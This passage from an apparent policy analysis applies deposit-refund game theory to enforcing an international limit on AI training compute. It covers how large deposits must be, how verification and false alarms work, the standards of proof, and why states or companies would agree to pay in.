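A hypothetical company has revenue of $30 billion a year, spends $40 billion a year on data centers, and is valued by investors at $600 billion. If a better model would raise its revenue by 20 percent for one year, and half of the increase would be profit, its temptation to exceed the compute limit is $3 billion. If the model would instead secure the company's lead and raise its value by 20 percent, the temptation is $120 billion. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a refund after a year, the deposit would have to exceed about $6.7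 billion in the first case and $267 billion in the second. Those sums equal two months and more than six years of the company's spending on data centers.

These figures illustrate the scale and are not estimates for any real developer. Investors who think rivals will soon catch up will favor something like the first calculation, and those who expect one company to dominate the market will favor the second. The terms of the agreement can also affect how large the deposit must be. If a company found in breach had to delete the model, it would keep little of the $120 billion.

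A state's temptation to break the agreement includes faster economic growth and military advantage, which has no market price. Aarne and Petrie's formula from the first section gives an idea of how much this temptation can vary. If continued cooperation is worth 1, a state that breaks the agreement with an even chance of winning can expect 0.45 times the value of winning. No deposit is needed at their preferred value of 1.5, but the value could be from 2 to 10 for an expansionist state. At 5, the temptation is 1.25 times the value of cooperation, and at 10 it is 3.5 times. If cooperation is worth 60, as it was for A over an indefinite term, the deposit would have to exceed 75 in the first case and 210 in the second, even with certain detection.

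The parties could sincerely disagree about these numbers, because nobody knows how much a given amount of extra compute would improve a model or how long the lead would last. But they also have reasons to mislead each other. A knows its own plans better than B does, and it could claim to have little interest in racing to justify a smaller deposit. B has a reason to overstate A's temptation, since that would justify a larger one.

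One way to avoid the problem is to base the deposit on the harm a breach does. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that when enforcement is certain, the best fine equals the harm. People then commit the harmful act only if they gain more than others lose, and the authorities don't have to know the size of the gain. In the two-party example, A's breach lowers B's payoff from 6 to −3. A deposit of 9 would cover that loss and exceed A's temptation of 4. B probably knows its own loss better than it knows A's gain, although it could exaggerate its loss too.

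Under this rule A would still break the limit if it gained more than 9. Polinsky and Shavell accept such breaches because the gain outweighs the harm, which makes sense for ordinary pollution. Governments that want a compute limit because they fear losing control of AI would be much less willing to let A pay to exceed it. If they counted even a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe as part of the harm, the deposit would probably be larger than anyone could pay.

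### When no affordable deposit is enough

Polinsky and Shavell also show that fines deter too little when the harm is greater than the offender's wealth, because a fine cannot take more than the offender has. A deposit has a tighter limit, since the holder can take only what the party has already paid in. Suppose A can deposit at most 20 and would receive its refund a year later. The deposit can deter any temptation below 18 if detection is certain, and any temptation below 9 if the probability of detection is 0.5. If A's temptation is 50, better inspections won't help, because even certain forfeiture would cost A too little.

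A 5 percent chance of a decisive advantage that A values at 1,000 creates a temptation of 50, so A need not expect to win. If A's advisers put the chance at 1 percent, the temptation falls to 10, and a deposit of 20 would be enough if detection is good. Much of the disagreement about deposits between states is therefore about small probabilities of very large gains.

The calculation also assumes that losing the money would matter to A after a successful breach. A state that expected to dominate its rivals might not care, or might expect to force the holder to return the deposit. Its leaders might then accept any loss the agreement could impose. A company's managers can also be hard to deter, because if the breach fails, most of the lost deposit may be their investors' money.

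In Gerber and Wichardt's model, a player's wealth limits how much the player can promise to contribute, because the player must afford both the contribution and the deposit. With the earlier figures, a contribution of 1 costs 10 and requires a deposit of 4, so the player needs wealth of 14. A player with 7 can promise only half as much. Wealth is probably less of a constraint for compute, because a party that stays within the limit buys fewer chips and can put some of the savings toward the deposit.

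Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting a large task into steps and returning the deposit after each one, so the player can reuse the money. If A's temptation of 4 accrued evenly over the year, and inspectors could find any breach within a quarter, a deposit just above 1 could cover each quarter in turn. B would have to respond as soon as a quarter ended with a breach. The method doesn't work if a training run yields all its value when it finishes, or if the temptation grows from one quarter to the next.

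Hovi and colleagues expected some countries to struggle to pay climate deposits, especially those short of cash after the financial crisis. A compute agreement would have fewer and richer members. For them, the bigger difficulty is likely to be how much they could gain by exceeding the limit. A deposit of 20 would do little to deter a member that could gain 50, even if the member could easily pay it.

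### Other deterrents can reduce the deposit

A deposit needs to offset only the temptation that other deterrents don't remove. A party has less to gain from excess compute if it fears causing an accident or if a lock makes the chips harder to misuse. Sanctions and retaliation add penalties after a breach. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) includes the effects of reputation in its analysis of deposits for environmental treaties.

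Suppose that in the last year B would respond to a proven breach with trade sanctions that cost A 5. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a refund after a year, the condition becomes 0.5 × (5 + 0.9D) > 4, and the required deposit falls from 8.9 to about 3.3. But sanctions also hurt B, so A may doubt that B will impose them. If A thinks there is only an even chance, the deposit has to exceed 6.1. The parties should therefore count another penalty only to the extent that they expect it to be imposed.

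Future cooperation can replace much of the deposit in earlier years. Salizzoni and colleagues compare what a player gets by continuing to cooperate, including its refund, with the most it can get by deviating once and being punished afterwards. In the second year of a three-year agreement, A gains 4 immediately from a breach. If the adjudicator finds the breach, B will exceed the limit in the third year and A will lose cooperation worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 today. With certain detection, this loss deters A without a deposit. At a detection probability of 0.5, the expected loss is 2.7, and a deposit above about 2.9 covers the remaining 1.3.

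A has that 5.4 to lose only if both parties expect to keep the limit in the third and last year. This requires the deposits to be at full size when that year begins, and without other deterrents, each must exceed 8.9. Otherwise both parties will exceed the limit in the third year, and the prospect of future cooperation will no longer deter them from exceeding it in the second.

Sanctions and retaliation also depend on someone finding the breach, so they are poor substitutes for inspection. At a detection probability of 0.1, the same trade sanctions would reduce the required deposit only from about 44 to 39, even if A were certain that B would impose them. Raising the detection probability to 0.5 would then reduce it to 3.3.

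## Deciding that a party has exceeded the limit

In practice, the detection probability depends on what evidence inspectors can collect and how much of it the adjudicator requires before a party loses its deposit. Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but they have to infer what the chips have been used for, and they can only do that for chips they know about.

### Evidence about known chips

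The simplest evidence is an inventory. Each party declares how many AI chips it has and where they are, and inspectors check this against manufacturers' sales records. The count gives an upper bound on total compute because a chip can do only so many operations in a year. Suppose sales records show that A bought a million chips like Nvidia's H100, but inspectors can account for only 980,000 of them. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the missing 20,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. This is 250 times the strictest of the proposed ceilings (10²⁴ FLOP) but only a quarter of the loosest (10²⁷).

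Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a party can hardly prove it has no secret data center. At best, it can account for so much of the known chip supply that little remains to hide. Even a complete inventory of known chips misses any that A made in secret, and it doesn't show what the declared chips were used for.

To tell whether a party has exceeded the limit, inspectors need instruments inside the data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Chips draw more power when they work harder, so inspectors can use a power meter to estimate total operations and compare the estimate with the jobs the party has declared. The meter cannot show what the operations were for. A network tap, which intercepts the data passing between chips, can help analysts check whether the declared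 jobs are the ones that ran. The most detailed evidence would come from signed records, made by the chips, of the code and data behind each model. But such records are only as reliable as the chips' security, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant features of its own and AMD's products. Baker and colleagues think all these methods could eventually work, but expect that parties will be able to get around them until much more research is done.

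Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and it can reveal hidden data centers as well as misuse of known ones. Whistleblowers may know what a training run was for without knowing how many operations it took, so they are mainly useful for telling inspectors where to look. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same share of a forfeited $10 billion deposit would be $1 billion to $3 billion, which is enough to tempt people to invent a breach, so the adjudicator would have to require corroboration.

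### Hidden and scattered chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy considers a compute limit low enough for smaller facilities to exceed. They think it could still be enforced at known facilities, because inspectors can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Tracking new chips would also remain feasible while only a handful of factories can make them, but finding hidden chips would become intractable.

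The main reason is cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a fairly small building. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the kind of equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning and draw about 100 kilowatts, similar to a mid-sized business. At the rate used above, the container would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 290 days. A facility of any size can also generate its own electricity to stay out of utility records.

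Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and a site with 100,000 could pass even the 10²⁷ ceiling in about 290 days. They cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

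The estimate of what satellites can see rests on a single classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the taxonomy also leaves out consumer graphics cards and assumes that each government enforces the rules honestly at home, so detection overall could be worse than it suggests.

A party could also avoid having a large facility by spreading one training run over many small sites. Rahman modeled this approach in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026). Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then sends a compressed summary of the changes over the internet for the sites to combine. The analysis assumes up to two years of training, connections of 100 megabits per second, and sites no larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, the size above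 which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require registration.

| Training compute | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The first row is the most reliable, since developers have already trained a model nearly that large over the internet, using about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The last row extrapolates a long way from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. It also overstates how good the developer's model would be, because small sites can't hold a model of the right size for so much training. By Rahman's estimate, the model would be about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

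Still, $1.6 million is trivial compared with a temptation of $4 billion, and an inspector who found one of the sites might be unable to prove it was part of a larger run. Rahman recommends a chip registry that verifies locations, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and a cap on the memory of unregistered clusters. The cap would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about half and force the developer to use more sites and so more staff, any of whom might talk. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but weak against states.

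### False alarms and the standard of proof

Mistakes can also cost an innocent party its deposit. A meter drifts or a clerk miscounts a shipment, and the adjudicator finds a breach that never happened. Let q be the false-alarm probability, the chance that this happens to a party that kept the limit. If B keeps the limit, A now gets 6 − qD on average by keeping it too, and 10 − pD by exceeding it. Keeping the limit is better when

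6 − qD > 10 − pD, or D > 4 / (p − q).

With a detection probability of 0.5 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1, the deposit must exceed 10, compared with 8 if there were no false alarms. If the refund arrives a year later, the deposit must exceed 11.1. A party that always stays within the limit loses an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 a year to false alarms, a sixth of what it gets from the agreement.

A deposit deters a party only if breaking the limit makes the party more likely to lose the deposit, and the deterrent is weaker when that increase is small. Suppose A could spread its training over small sites so well that a breach raised its chance of forfeiture only from 10 percent to 14 percent. The deposit would then have to exceed 100 to deter a breach, and a compliant party would lose 10 a year on average, more than the 6 it gets from keeping the limit. The parties would do better to spend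 money on inspection than to pay larger deposits.

With a higher standard of proof, the adjudicator will find fewer innocent parties in breach but let more guilty ones go. The table shows how this might work, using invented probabilities.

| Standard of proof | Chance of a finding after a breach | Chance of a finding after compliance | Deposit must exceed | Average yearly loss if compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
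| Any unexplained anomaly | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Moderate, as in the example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Strict | 0.4 | 0.02 | 10.5 | 0.21 |
| Near certainty | 0.1 | 0.001 | 40.4 | 0.04 |

At the smallest deposit that deters, a compliant party's average loss is 4 / (p/q − 1), so it depends only on p/q, how many times likelier a finding is after a breach than after compliance. In the table, moving from the moderate standard to the strict one barely changes the deposit and cuts this loss by almost four fifths. Requiring near certainty would quadruple the deposit for little further benefit. Real probabilities could favor a different standard, but parties that can afford a larger deposit should generally accept missing some breaches to get fewer false findings.

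False alarms also accumulate. If two parties always comply and each has a 10 percent chance of a false finding each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 88 percent. At 2 percent, it is still about a third. If the parties retaliate forever after any finding, as in the first section, one false finding ends the agreement.

The adjudicator has to apply the agreed standard to the evidence and ignore the fact that the deposit makes a breach unlikely. If deposits worked perfectly, nobody would exceed the limit, and any finding that a party had done so would be wrong. An adjudicator that dismissed evidence for this reason would refund every deposit, and A could then exceed the limit without losing its own.

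Appeals help if they overturn mistaken findings more often than correct ones. Suppose an appeal overturns 80 percent of false findings and 10 percent of correct ones. Starting from the moderate standard, the probability of losing the deposit becomes 0.45 for a violator and 0.02 for a compliant party, so a deposit of 9.3 is enough and a compliant party loses about 0.19 a year on average. But if the appeal body overturns half of all findings regardless of merit, perhaps to avoid conflict between governments, the deposit has to exceed 20 and a compliant party still loses 1. An appeal can't delay payment, since the holder already has the money.

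The adjudicator could also take only part of the deposit when the evidence is weak. In the table, some evidence meets the moderate standard but not the strict one, and this weaker evidence is found against 10 percent of violators and 8 percent of compliant parties. If the holder took half the deposit for this weaker evidence and all of it for evidence that met the strict standard, the deposit would have to exceed 10.3. A compliant party would lose 0.62 a year on average, about three times as much as under the strict standard alone.

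If evidence is almost as likely to appear when a party has complied as when it has not, it is better used to order another inspection than to conclude that the party exceeded the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then moving through focused investigations, more intrusive monitoring and a temporary shutdown before imposing partial penalties.

### What counts toward the limit

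Even with perfect records, the parties could disagree about which operations count. A limit on training usually still allows inference, which means running finished models. But developers also use inference to make better models, for example by training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, say that DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling its more powerful R1, yet the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the compute used to train R1.

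Casper and colleagues recommend counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including compute for generating data and for training any model the system learned from. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society. In a deposit scheme, that exemption would cause disputes, because safety work often makes a model more capable too, and billions of dollars could depend on how a party labels it. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemized report.

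The adjudicator can sometimes rule out a violation without deciding which part of a customer's compute was used for training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that the total compute a customer uses is an upper bound on the compute used for any single job. If the total is below the limit, no training run can have exceeded it. But inference alone can take a large facility past 10²⁴ FLOP within days, so if the limit is low, this test can clear only small users.

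When chips are rented, it may be unclear whose deposit is at risk. Suppose a company from B rents chips in A and uses them for a run above the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest giving cloud providers and host governments a duty to report violations. The adjudicator can then hold B responsible if A reports the run promptly, or treat A as complicit if A stays silent. The rule would need an exception for a host that could not reasonably have noticed the run.

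Developers could also split a run to stay below the limit. Splitting it into many small jobs inside monitored data centers doesn't help much, because inspectors can check jobs at random. If one job in a thousand belongs to the run and inspectors check a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one, though they still have to recognize it as part of the run.

Splitting a run between companies is harder to deal with. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They would generally not count the compute behind freely available models, though they suggest counting it for models the same developer released in the previous six months. One company could therefore publish a half-trained model for another to finish, and if the two had no formal partnership, the second would count only the compute it used itself. A compute agreement could close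 this gap by counting all the compute used to train a model, whoever did the training.

### Gains from better algorithms

A deposit tied to compute does not limit progress that needs no extra compute. If A finds a training method that gets the same result with a third of the operations, it can train a much better model within the limit and get its whole deposit back. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods have recently become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁷ FLOP runs in a little over six years. If efficiency instead grew by 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes it would under a strict treaty, it would take 17 years.

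Scher argues that a lasting halt would also have to restrict research. But research is even easier to hide than training. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. If the chance of detecting forbidden research were 0.02, with no false alarms, a temptation of 4 would require a deposit above 200. A compute limit would still slow some of this research, because several of the most important improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs.

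### Automatic and judged triggers

The agreement could make forfeiture automatic when a specified event occurs, such as a reading above the limit on a sealed meter. This would be fast, and there would be no judge to pressure or accuse of wanting the money. But a faulty sensor could cost a party billions, and a rival might sabotage a sensor to cause that loss. An automatic trigger also can't respond to chips that have no meter.

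*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, explains that detection deters less if a cheat can pass off technical anomalies as malfunctions, and that the agreement soon collapses if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating. The draft calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that always ends by attributing the anomaly to error or malice. It does not specify that procedure, although designing it is the hardest part.

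One option is to trigger inspections automatically but leave forfeiture to an adjudicator's judgment. Harack and colleagues give the example of a sealed container of chips that must be brought in for reinspection if it loses contact for more than a set number of seconds. They also suggest bringing in human assessors when automated checks indicate a problem. The adjudicator could decide on forfeiture after learning whether the container had lost power or someone had opened it.

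Inspection works only if the party lets the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a refusal. The adjudicator can presume that the party broke the limit, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make refusal an offense in itself. Either way, the penalty for refusing must exceed what a violator expects to lose from an inspection. Suppose the deposit is 10 and an inspection would expose a breach with probability 0.9. A violator expects to lose 9 by admitting the inspectors, so it will refuse if the penalty for refusing is only 5.

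However, an innocent party may also refuse inspection. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose secrets about his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack him. Western governments later made confident claims about Iraqi weapons that were badly wrong. A party that turns inspectors away from a military site should therefore have another way to clear itself, such as admitting neutral experts who may report only whether the site complies. If it rejects every reasonable alternative, it should lose the whole deposit.

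The burden of proof could also depend on which chips are in dispute. A party can reasonably be expected to account for chips that sales records show it bought. If B claims that A has other chips, B should have to produce enough evidence to justify an inspection, because A can't prove that they don't exist.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right, so there is little experience of how governments would respond.

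## Why a party would agree to pay in

Nobody can make the United States or China pay a deposit on its compute the way a government can make shoppers pay one on a bottle, so each party will pay in only if it prefers that to staying out. A party that stays out keeps its money, can use as much compute as it likes, and may hope that the others will restrain themselves without it.

### An agreement that starts only if everyone pays

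Gerber and Wichardt (2009) designed a two-stage mechanism in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*. In the first stage, every player decides whether to pay a deposit. If anyone declines, those who paid get their deposits back and the players carry on without an agreement. If everyone pays, the second stage begins, and each player gets its deposit back once it has contributed its agreed share.

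A party's reason to pay comes from what happens in the second stage. Suppose A and B are considering a one-year agreement with a deposit large enough to deter a breach, leaving aside false alarms and lost interest for now. If both have paid, each does better by keeping the limit, so both keep it and each gets 6. If either has declined, any deposit is returned, both exceed the limit, and each gets 0.

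Both parties can foresee this when they decide whether to pay. If B pays, A gets 6 by paying and 0 by declining. If B declines, A gets 0 either way. Paying is therefore never worse for A than declining, and it is better whenever B pays.

That makes joint payment an equilibrium, but joint refusal is one too, since A gains nothing by paying alone. Gerber and Wichardt showed in the 2007 version of their paper that the same is true in larger groups whenever at least two players decline, because no single player can then start the agreement by changing its mind.

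A fee for the holder makes this problem slightly worse. If the holder keeps a small part of every deposit even when the agreement fails to start, a party that pays while another declines loses the fee. Gerber and Wichardt found that exactly two equilibria remain in this case, one in which everybody pays and one in which nobody does. The risk is small, though. With a fee of 0.12 and a possible gain of 6, A should pay as long as it sees more than a 2 percent chance that B will pay.

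Gerber and Wichardt compare the deposit to a smoker's public announcement that he is quitting. The smoker wants to stop but doesn't trust himself to stick to it, so he makes failure more embarrassing. A government that sincerely wants a compute limit might pay a deposit for the same reason, especially if it worries about what its successor will do.

Under the 2009 mechanism, a player can collect its refund as soon as it shows that it has contributed money or cut emissions. This is hard to carry over to a compute agreement, because a party complies by not exceeding a limit and can't show that it has complied for the year until the year is over. The holder keeps the party's money until then.

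### What happens if some parties can stay out

Suppose the agreement bound whoever paid, whether or not the others did. If A paid and B didn't, A would keep to the limit to avoid losing its deposit while B exceeded it, so A would get −3 and B would get 10. Paying would have the same payoffs as keeping the limit in the original game without deposits, so each party would do better not to pay, whatever the other did. Nobody would join the agreement, even though the deposit would be enough to make members comply.

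Requiring everyone to pay removes the −3 payoff, because a party that pays can't end up restrained alone. It also removes the payoff of 10, because a party that declines can't profit from the other's restraint.

With more than two parties, some may want to start the agreement without the last one. In the earlier example from Gerber and Wichardt's model, contributing one unit costs the contributor 10 and benefits every player by 6. With three players, each gets 3 × 6 − 10 = 8 if all contribute. If only two contribute, they get 2 each and the third gets 12, so each player would like to be the one left out when two members are enough to start the agreement. Requiring all three to join removes that incentive, because a player that stays out prevents the agreement from starting and gets 0 instead of 8.

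The group of two is a stable coalition, which *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) defines as one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. A member that left would end the agreement and get 0 instead of 2, while an outsider that joined would get 8 instead of 12. Economists often call such agreements "self-enforcing". McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, find the term misleading because it describes who joins but not whether the members comply.

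Stable coalitions also tend to be small when the benefits of cooperation are large, which McEvoy and McGinty (2023) call a paradox. The three-player example shows how this can happen. If each contribution gave every player only 4, two contributors would each get 8 at a cost of 10, so the agreement would need all three players, and all three would join for a gain of 2 each. At a benefit of 6, two contributors each get 12, which more than covers their cost, so the agreement works without the third player, who stays out.

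*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment comparing agreements that required every player to join with agreements that required only some. Players first decided whether to join and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, the members got their deposits back and everyone could contribute voluntarily. Agreements that required everyone to join achieved nearly all the possible gains from cooperation. When only some players had to join, deposits worked far less well and in some cases disrupted cooperation.

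People are not always as calculating as the three players above. *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs* reports an experiment without deposits in which players could join a subgroup that shared the cost of contributing. Outsiders often gave more than the minimum, and partners often gave less than the maximum. Some outsiders to a compute agreement might show more restraint than theory predicts, but it would be unwise to design the agreement around that.

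The universal rule has its own weakness, because the other parties may not want to apply it. If the third player in the example declines, the other two get 0 by giving up and 2 by going ahead without it, so the third player may decline and wait for them to change the rule. The holder's charter could require it to return the deposits, but the other two could sign a new agreement the next day. A and B don't have this problem, because neither would want to restrain itself alone.

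Requiring every party to pay gives each one a veto, which it can use to bargain for a looser limit. Full membership achieves little if the parties promise almost nothing. In the experiment reported in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), most players joined and complied, but their pledges were too weak to reduce emissions.

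### The range of workable deposits

In his analysis of environmental treaties, McEvoy sets two requirements for enforcement. The penalty must be large enough to deter a violation, and the parties must believe that someone will impose it. The deposit must also cost little enough that a party intending to comply is willing to join.

This calculation returns to the one-year agreement and includes the full costs. The detection probability p is 0.5, the false-alarm probability q is 0.1, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and the refund arrives after a year. The calculation leaves out retaliation, as in the last year of any fixed term.

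A pays D today. If it keeps the limit, it gets D back with probability 1 − q, and the wait reduces the value of that refund by a tenth. On average, membership costs a compliant party

D − δ(1 − q)D = D − 0.9 × 0.9 × D = 0.19D.

If the agreement fails to start, A gets 0. If both parties join and comply, A gets 6 before the cost of its deposit. Joining therefore pays if 0.19D is less than 6, which means the deposit must be below about 31.6. The deposit must also exceed 4 / (0.9 × 0.4), the earlier minimum of about 11.1 for deterring a breach. If T is a party's temptation and G is its gain from an agreement that everyone keeps, the general condition is

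T / (δ(p − q)) < D < G / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

A deposit of 12 is near the bottom of this range. It costs a compliant party 2.28, with 1.20 for the wait and 1.08 for the risk of a false alarm. That is more than a third of the 6 that A gets from the agreement, but it leaves A with 3.72. At a deposit of 30, A would keep only 0.30.

A deposit of 12 deters a breach worth up to 4.32, which leaves little room for error in estimating what a party would gain from one. A deposit of 20 would deter a breach worth up to 7.2, but it would cost each party 3.80. The parties would probably want a deposit between the two, depending on how unsure they were of each other's motives.

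As the probability of detection falls, the smallest deposit that deters A rises, but the largest deposit A would accept stays the same. The two are equal at a probability of about 0.24. Below that, any deposit large enough to deter A is more than A would accept.

If the holder paid about 11 percent a year in interest on the refund, enough to make up for the wait, the range of workable deposits would widen considerably, to anything between 10 and 60. A deposit of 12 would then cost 1.20, and the lowest workable detection probability would fall to about 0.17.

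The cost of waiting also changes how the standards of proof compare. The table uses the invented probabilities from the previous section and again excludes interest.

| Standard of proof | Smallest deposit that deters | Largest deposit worth paying | Cost of the smallest deposit if compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unexplained anomaly | 11.1 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| Moderate | 11.1 | 31.6 | 2.1 |
| Strict | 11.7 | 50.8 | 1.4 |
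| Near certainty | 44.9 | 59.5 | 4.5 |

The near-certainty standard gave the lowest losses from false alarms, but it is the most expensive of the four standards once the parties include the cost of each going without a very large deposit for a year. With that cost included, the strict standard is the cheapest, and it leaves a wide range of workable deposits.

### Uncertain benefits and small deposits

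Nobody can be sure the agreement is worth 6 to A. If A thinks the figure is equally likely to be 0 or 12, the average is still 6, and a party that judges by averages should join. In their 2017 experiment, Cherry and McEvoy found that deposits remained highly effective when players were uncertain about the benefits of contributing.

Disagreement about the average is a bigger obstacle. If A's advisers value the agreement at only 2, A will refuse a deposit that costs 2.28, however much B thinks both would gain. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could easily differ this much in how they value the agreement.

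In the same experiment, deposits could help even when they were too small to deter free riding. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that making a deposit helps people coordinate. This is plausible for people who are willing to cooperate as long as others do, since paying is some sign of good intentions.

A's payment would not reliably show B that A plans to comply. With a deposit of only 5, if B complies, A gets 5.05 on average by complying too and 10 − 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 7.25 by cheating. A party that planned to cheat would therefore willingly pay 5 to make its rival hold back. With a deposit of 12, A gets 3.72 by complying and 3.40 by cheating, so it would do better to comply, though it would still rather join and cheat than stay out.

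*Providing global public goods using monetary deposits* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work with theory and experiments.

### What laboratory results can show about states

Experiments of this kind usually recruit students and pay them modest sums. They are useful for comparing rules, as in the 2013 comparison of full and partial participation, because the experimenter can change one rule and keep the rest the same. But an experiment with students cannot show how much a government would gain from a lead in AI, or whether a legislature would approve a $12 billion deposit.

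Laboratory conditions are also unusually favorable to deposits. Players can trust the experimenter to hold the money and follow the refund rule, and they cannot threaten the experimenter to get a deposit back. Researchers describing their own climate experiment for the Frankfurt School, a German business school, write that real negotiations involve many countries, political incentives and questions of trust, while laboratory experiments can provide causal evidence about how people behave.

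For these reasons, the failures probably apply to states more than the successes do. If partial participation causes trouble when everyone trusts the holder, it is likely to cause trouble between rival governments too. The near-perfect results under full participation are encouraging because they show that people can understand and use the mechanism, but they leave most of the political difficulty untested.

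A compute agreement might benefit from having few members, since Kosfeld and Detemple (2025) report that larger groups have more difficulty forming institutions. But the members' inexperience may be a disadvantage. Gerber and Wichardt cite experiments in which people could choose between a group that punished free riders and one that didn't. Participants learned to prefer the group with punishment, and most then contributed in full. Governments negotiating their first compute agreement would not have had this chance to learn.

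### A leader with more to lose

So far, A and B have had the same payoffs. Suppose instead that A is ahead and would get 4 in an open race, while B would still get 0. If both keep the limit, A still gets 6, so it gains only 2 from the agreement. The most it would pay as a deposit is 2 / 0.19, or about 10.5. Its temptation is still 4, so deterring it takes a deposit of more than 11.1, which is more than it would pay. With these probabilities, a party has to gain at least 2.1 from the agreement for a deposit to work, slightly more than half its temptation.

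With deposits of 12, joining would leave A 0.28 worse off and B 3.72 better off. To compensate A, B could give the holder 1 to pass on when it refunds A's deposit. Allowing for the wait and the risk of a false alarm, this would be worth 0.81 to A, enough to make joining worthwhile. A would lose this payment if the adjudicator found it in breach, so the payment would also strengthen the deterrent slightly.

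The Frankfurt School researchers found that transfers between unequal countries made success more likely and left both donors and recipients better off. In their experiment, however, the money went to countries that could cut emissions cheaply. Here it would go to the party that would lose the most by restraining itself, which is also the stronger rival. B's government might have trouble explaining the payments to its voters.

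The limits could also differ between parties. In Gerber and Wichardt's model, each player has its own share to contribute and will join only if its gain from everyone's contributions exceeds that share. In the three-player example, if the other two contribute 1 unit each, the third gains from the agreement as long as its own share is below 3 units. A leader might accept a somewhat heavier burden than the others, but it will stay out if its limit is too burdensome, whatever the size of the deposit.

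### A follower with less money

Suppose A and B have the original payoffs, but B can raise only 8 for its deposit. A could add 4 to B's deposit. If the whole refund went to B, B would have 12 to lose and would comply. But A would have given away 4 and spent 2.28 on its own deposit, a total of 6.28, which is more than the 6 it gets from the agreement. If A's 4 came back to A instead, A would spend much less, but B would still risk only its own 8.

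Better inspection is a more promising solution. If inspectors watched B closely enough to raise the detection probability to about 0.66 without causing more false alarms, a deposit of 8 would deter B. B might resent being inspected more closely than A, but it could prefer that to borrowing the money. Splitting the year into quarters, as in the earlier example, could also reduce the deposit to an amount B can afford.

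B may not need to deposit as much as A. Gerber and Wichardt let each player's deposit depend on what that player would gain by not contributing. If B has fewer chips and its temptation is only 2.5, a deposit of 7 is enough. Equal deposits look fair and are easier to negotiate, but they could needlessly exclude a poorer party or leave a richer one undeterred.

### Outsiders who never join

Even if A and B both pay, other states may keep developing AI without a limit. Suppose a third state, C, stays outside the agreement, and its competition lowers the payoff A and B each get for keeping the limit from 6 to 3, while all other payoffs stay the same. A now gains only 3 from the agreement, and its temptation rises from 4 to 7 because it can still get 10 by exceeding the limit. No deposit would work, because it would have to be above 19.4 to deter a breach and below 15.8 for A to join.

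With these figures, the agreement can survive an outsider that costs each member up to about 2.5 a year, which gives a rough test of who has to be included. A and B could ignore a developer far behind them, but if C could cost them each more than 2.5 a year, they should start only if C also pays in. C would then have a veto, which it might use if it expected to do well in an open race.

The test also depends on how long the agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues think another developer could catch up within a couple of years, so an outsider that is harmless in the first year could make the agreement unworkable by the third.

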